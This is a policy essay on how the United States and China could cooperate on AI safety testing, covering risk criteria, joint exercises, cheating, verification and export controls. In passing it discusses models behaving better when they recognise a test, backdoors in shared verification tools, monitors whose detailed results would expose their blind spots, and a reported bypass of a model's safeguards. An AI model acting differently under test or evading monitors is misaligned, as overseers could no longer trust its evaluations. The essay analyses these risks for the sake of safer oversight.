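Elicitation methods help a rival by making its models perform better. Asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some reasoning models now have this request in their standing instructions. A tester who shared an equally effective trick with a foreign institute could end up improving that country's models.

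A test also becomes less useful as more people see it, because published tasks end up in training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's 200 tasks, and then the answers to 50 of them leak into the training data of its next version. The new version solves those 50 from memory and 40% of the other 150, for a total of 110, or 55%. Its score has risen by 15 points although it is no more dangerous.

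Results are sensitive too. If an American institute reported that an unreleased model had solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the best Chinese model had solved 45%, Chinese officials would learn how far behind they were and which skills to work on. A hard test also lets anyone who wants to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

### The criteria of Bucknall and colleagues

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could do harm:

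1. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere.
2. It could help a rival's AI more than one's own.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid.
4. It could give someone an opportunity to do damage directly, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

They then rate the risk in four areas of research:

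| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

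They favour protocols because writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. They include in this area the definition of an AI incident and the risk levels at which a developer should act.

Bucknall and colleagues base their case for verification on how it differs from evaluation. An evaluator who examines a model may discover abilities that its developer did not know about, whereas a verifier only checks what the developer has already said, such as how much computing power it used, so the two sides can decide in advance what the verifier will learn. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They admit that an inspector in a data centre might also see how its owner protects it, and that a rival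 could build a backdoor into a shared verification tool and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The ranking seems broadly right, but it covers only the risks, because Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later work. Protocols rank as safest partly because negotiators can leave out anything sensitive, but doing so may make a protocol less useful for testing dangerous abilities. The areas are also very broad. "Evaluations" covers both a test for biased answers, which reveals almost nothing to a rival, and a test for help with nuclear weapons. The paper rates joint testing as riskier than writing protocols, even though two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, and might be expected to favour cooperation.

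### Ten things a state could share

The four criteria are more useful when applied to individual items, as in this table. The judgements are rough and apply to the case where the two states are the United States and China.

| Item | Benefit | Main risk | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Each side understands the other's reports and warnings | Very little | Unofficial talks, then a glossary that both governments adopt |
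| Statistical practice | Both can tell a real gap from luck | Very little | Measurement institutes, perhaps under the science agreement |
| Reporting templates | Readers can see what a test covered | A blank field shows what a state is hiding | A technical group under the official AI dialogue |
| Test software | The same tasks run the same way in both countries | Backdoors; some help to ordinary AI development | Public release, so that anyone can inspect the code |
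| Harmless stand-in tasks | Institutes can compare their skill | Leaks; success may not predict dangerous skill | A joint exercise in a third country |
| Severity thresholds | Both governments become alarmed at the same point | Showing which attacks a state can't stop | Semi-official talks, then official ones |
| Dangerous biology and cyber tasks | The most direct measure of the worst risks | Teaching the skill; exposing military and intelligence secrets | None, beyond naming the general topics in official talks |
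| Elicitation methods | Testers miss fewer dangerous abilities | Improving the rival's models | Published research, for methods already widely known |
| Raw results | Others can find errors and score the answers again | Revealing a state's lead; supplying training data | A joint exercise, for public models only |
| Model access | Foreign testers need not rely on a report | Copying, theft and the search for weaknesses | Public versions, or testers from a third country |

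The United States and China could share the first three items now, and the Network's guidance already covers much of their content. Test software is nearly as easy to share. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing tools such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot probably reveal no national secrets, and the Network used both in its first exercise.

Severity thresholds are grouped with protocols, but sharing them takes more care than that suggests. Two governments could safely agree that a model is a concern if it can do a week of a professional hacker's work by itself. But if they specified how quickly a model must get past the defences of a particular type of power station, they would show attackers how good those defences are.

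Elicitation methods are the hardest case because teaching Chinese testers to get more out of a model would improve their safety tests but also make Chinese models stronger. Without that skill, the testers may approve a model that is dangerous to Americans as well. Much of the skill is also tacit, and Ding found that rivals rarely share tacit knowledge unless their engineers already know each other. Sharing a method only after it appears in published research would lose some of the safety benefit, but it would give the other side little that it couldn't find for itself.

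At first, the United States would probably give China more know-how than it received. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites research which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged Western companies' tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. The exchange could still be worthwhile for the United States, since the worst accidents with a Chinese model would also do harm outside China, but similar imbalances made American officials regret earlier exchanges.

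Bucknall and colleagues also suggest testing the software that watches AI agents and stops them when they misbehave, a subject officials might overlook. They think this carries less risk than testing the models. Sharing detailed results for a monitor in use would still be unwise, because they would show an attacker what the monitor misses.

### Comparing results without showing the work

Each side can protect sensitive results by running an agreed test on its own models, at home, and reporting only whether each model passed. Suppose the two governments agree on 100 tasks and decide that a model passes if it solves fewer than half of them. China would learn that an American model had passed, but not whether it had solved 5% of the tasks or 45%.

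Even yes-or-no answers about whether a model's score passes a threshold can reveal the score if one side can keep asking about the same model with new thresholds. It could start with 50%, then try 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would reveal the score to within about a percentage point, because seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish $2^7 = 128$ possibilities. The governments should therefore fix the threshold in advance and allow one answer per model.

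A bare pass or fail is also unreliable near the threshold. A model that would solve 45% of a very large set of similar tasks should pass. But on a test of 100 tasks, chance moves the score by about five percentage points either way, so the model will reach 50% and fail about one time in six. Two honest institutes could therefore give opposite verdicts on the same model. Allowing a third result, "too close to call", would prevent some pointless accusations.

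A third country could also host the tests. Singapore is a natural choice because its institute helped lead the Network's exercises and its scientific meetings attract Chinese companies and researchers. The host could write tasks that neither side had seen, hold the answers, and reveal both sides' results at the same time. In a more ambitious version, Singaporean testers would examine each country's private models and give the other country only the verdict. Their institute would then hold secrets about both countries' best models, making it an obvious target for both countries' spies.

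The simplest option is for both sides to test the same open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Either side can repeat the other's work, so neither has to take a result on trust. The results wouldn't apply directly to the private models that worry the two governments most, but they would show whether the two sides' institutes measure the same thing. Until the governments know that, neither can learn much from the other's report that a private model passed.

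### A joint exercise from start to finish

Suppose the American centre CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory agree to test an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, so that neither is judging its rival's product. Singapore's institute hosts the test. In each task, the model has to find a hidden file on an imaginary office network running made-up software. This requires some of the skills used in real hacking, but the software's flaws exist nowhere else, so a leaked answer would not help anyone break into a real computer.

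1. *Protocol.* The three bodies agree in English and Chinese on the instructions, tools, time limits and scoring. They also decide what they will publish, before anyone knows who will look bad.
2. *Tasks.* The American and Chinese teams each write 120 tasks. Singapore checks them for faults and for any resemblance to real systems. It then picks 100 from each team for the test and uses others for practice.
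3. *Model.* Singapore publishes a hash of the model file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Each team downloads the model and checks that its copy produces the same code.
4. *First round.* Both teams run all 200 tasks once, with identical instructions and tools.
5. *Second round.* Each team uses its own elicitation methods to get the best score it can, and keeps those methods to itself.
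6. *Results.* Each team sends Singapore a hash of its results before it sees the other's, so that neither can adjust its numbers afterwards. Singapore then opens both sets.
7. *Explanation.* The teams look for the cause of any gap in the first round and publish a joint report.

Suppose the American team gets 38% in the first round and the Chinese team gets 49%. Of the 38 tasks that only one team's run solved, the Shanghai run solved 30. Luck would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand exercises. Because the model is public and the network is imaginary, the teams can exchange full logs. They find that the American computers stopped each attempt after ten minutes, while the protocol allowed thirty. The Americans correct the limit, run the test again and get 47%.

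In the second round the American team gets 68% and the Chinese team 55%, and neither explains how it got its score. The Chinese team now knows that better testers can find abilities its own methods miss, so it should be more cautious when it passes a model at home. This helps keep everyone safe, but some American officials would object to letting the Chinese side know that better methods exist. Singapore could reveal less by keeping both second-round scores to itself and warning a team only if it fell more than ten points behind.

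Translation and security reviews would probably make this exercise take at least twice as long as the Network's first one, but that is still fast enough for the methods to be useful.

### How a state could cheat

Cheating becomes much easier once states report on their own private models, because an institute could deliberately test them badly. The host could check an institute's skill by giving it a model with a planted ability and seeing whether it finds that ability, but a team that passes this check may still test a leading domestic company's models less rigorously.

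A state could also report false results. To make this riskier, the host could ask for the records of 20 tasks, chosen at random from the 200, and check them against the reported scores. If the state had falsified ten results, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

$$1 - \binom{190}{20}\bigg/\binom{200}{20} \approx 0.66.$$

A two-in-three chance of exposure would discourage many governments. But the host can catch only mismatches between the records and the reported scores, which a determined state could avoid by forging the records too.

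A state could mislead others without forging any results by testing a different model, such as an older or weaker version of the one it plans to release. Publishing a hash of the model file before the test would commit the state to that file. Someone would still have to confirm that the company later deployed the same file, which would mean inspecting computers the company would rather keep private.

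Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so even an honest institute could test the right model properly and still report a misleading result. Neither country is safer when it misjudges its own models, which makes test recognition a good subject for joint research, although a government that wanted a favourable result might be slow to investigate. The researchers would have to be careful about what they publish, because a model trained on a description of a disguised test may learn to recognise it.

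### What verification research offers

In their 2024 Venice statement, which Noema published in full, Chinese and Western scientists asked for research into ways to check a developer's test results without exposing private information. They hoped states could later use the same methods to check each other's safety claims. They also wanted dedicated funding for safety and verification research to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

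The method most relevant to testing uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that is meant to run a program without letting the computer's owner read or change it. A Chinese company could load its model and an American institute its tasks, and each would receive the score without seeing what the other had put in. If the company also ran its public service inside such an environment, the institute could confirm that customers were getting the model it had tested.

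*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as nearly solved in theory for basic tests. In practice, existing chips may not be secure enough, because the attacker would have a government's resources. Both sides would also have to accept the chip's maker. Chinese officials could suspect a hidden weakness in an American chip for the same reason that Pakistani officials distrusted American weapon locks.

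Other researchers want to monitor data centres instead of individual tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be training an undeclared model. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks on large-scale AI, all designed to protect company and state secrets. Some of the checks would miss large systems that a state runs in secret, for example to carry out cyberattacks.

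Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, would be stronger than any test. But Bucknall and colleagues consider existing methods inadequate for language models and for agents that deal with people.

Governments can fund better chips, which could solve part of the problem, but it is harder to say when the tests themselves will be good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the science of evaluation must progress substantially before a test can give strong guarantees between states. Even if a secure chip proves that a model scored 30%, a better tester might have got 60%. There is also no sign that rival states have tried any of these methods on each other. For now, the only exercises that work are those that need little verification, such as a joint test of a public model.

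### What the law allows

Export controls could stop an exchange even if both governments' testers wanted it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then restored global access to Fable, but Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

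Mayer Brown doubts that the department had the authority. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. But the order shows how export controls could obstruct a joint test. While it was in force, a Singaporean tester, like a Chinese one, would have needed a licence to send Fable a single question. American law also defines controlled "technology" to include information necessary for using a controlled item, so a cautious lawyer might worry about sharing detailed advice on how to elicit a controlled model's abilities.

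The order reportedly came after another American company told officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. That finding helped to shut down a company's best product, so other developers may now be slower to share such findings with anyone.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). These are also the systems most worth testing. The draft would ban some exports, including the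 core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The exceptions in the Chinese draft leave room for joint testing:

| Way of testing a Chinese model | Position under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Download a model that is already public | Outside the controls |
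| Question a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Release a new model openly | Simplified licensing if it contains restricted technology |
| Send a private model to a host in Singapore | Controlled if it contains restricted technology |

The Chinese draft would let an American institute query a Chinese model over the internet, while the June American order treated the same kind of access as an export. China may not stay more permissive. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, as AsiaOne notes. However, by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration under the Chinese system to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

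### Why distillation makes testing harder

American complaints about Chinese distillation affect joint tests because test records can also be used as training data. Developers routinely train small models on the output of their own larger ones, so the complaints are mostly about training on another developer's output without permission, not the technique itself.

A test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 2,000 records, far fewer than the answers a popular model gives its customers every day. But the successful records from a hacking test show a strong model solving hard problems in the field where governments least want to help a rival. The two sides should therefore exchange full records only for models that are already public.

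If a Chinese institute tested an American model through an ordinary account by sending it thousands of carefully varied questions, the company's security staff could easily mistake the test for distillation and block it. The institute could register its accounts beforehand and state how many questions it would ask, but the company would still have to trust the institute not to train a model on the answers.

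Measures against distillation can also weaken the tests. A company that hides its model's written reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but outside testers lose one of the best ways to tell whether the model has recognised a test. A testing body in the company's own country could read the reasoning and report only how often the model mentioned being tested. American officials would probably accept that arrangement, but Chinese officials would have to trust a number they could not check.
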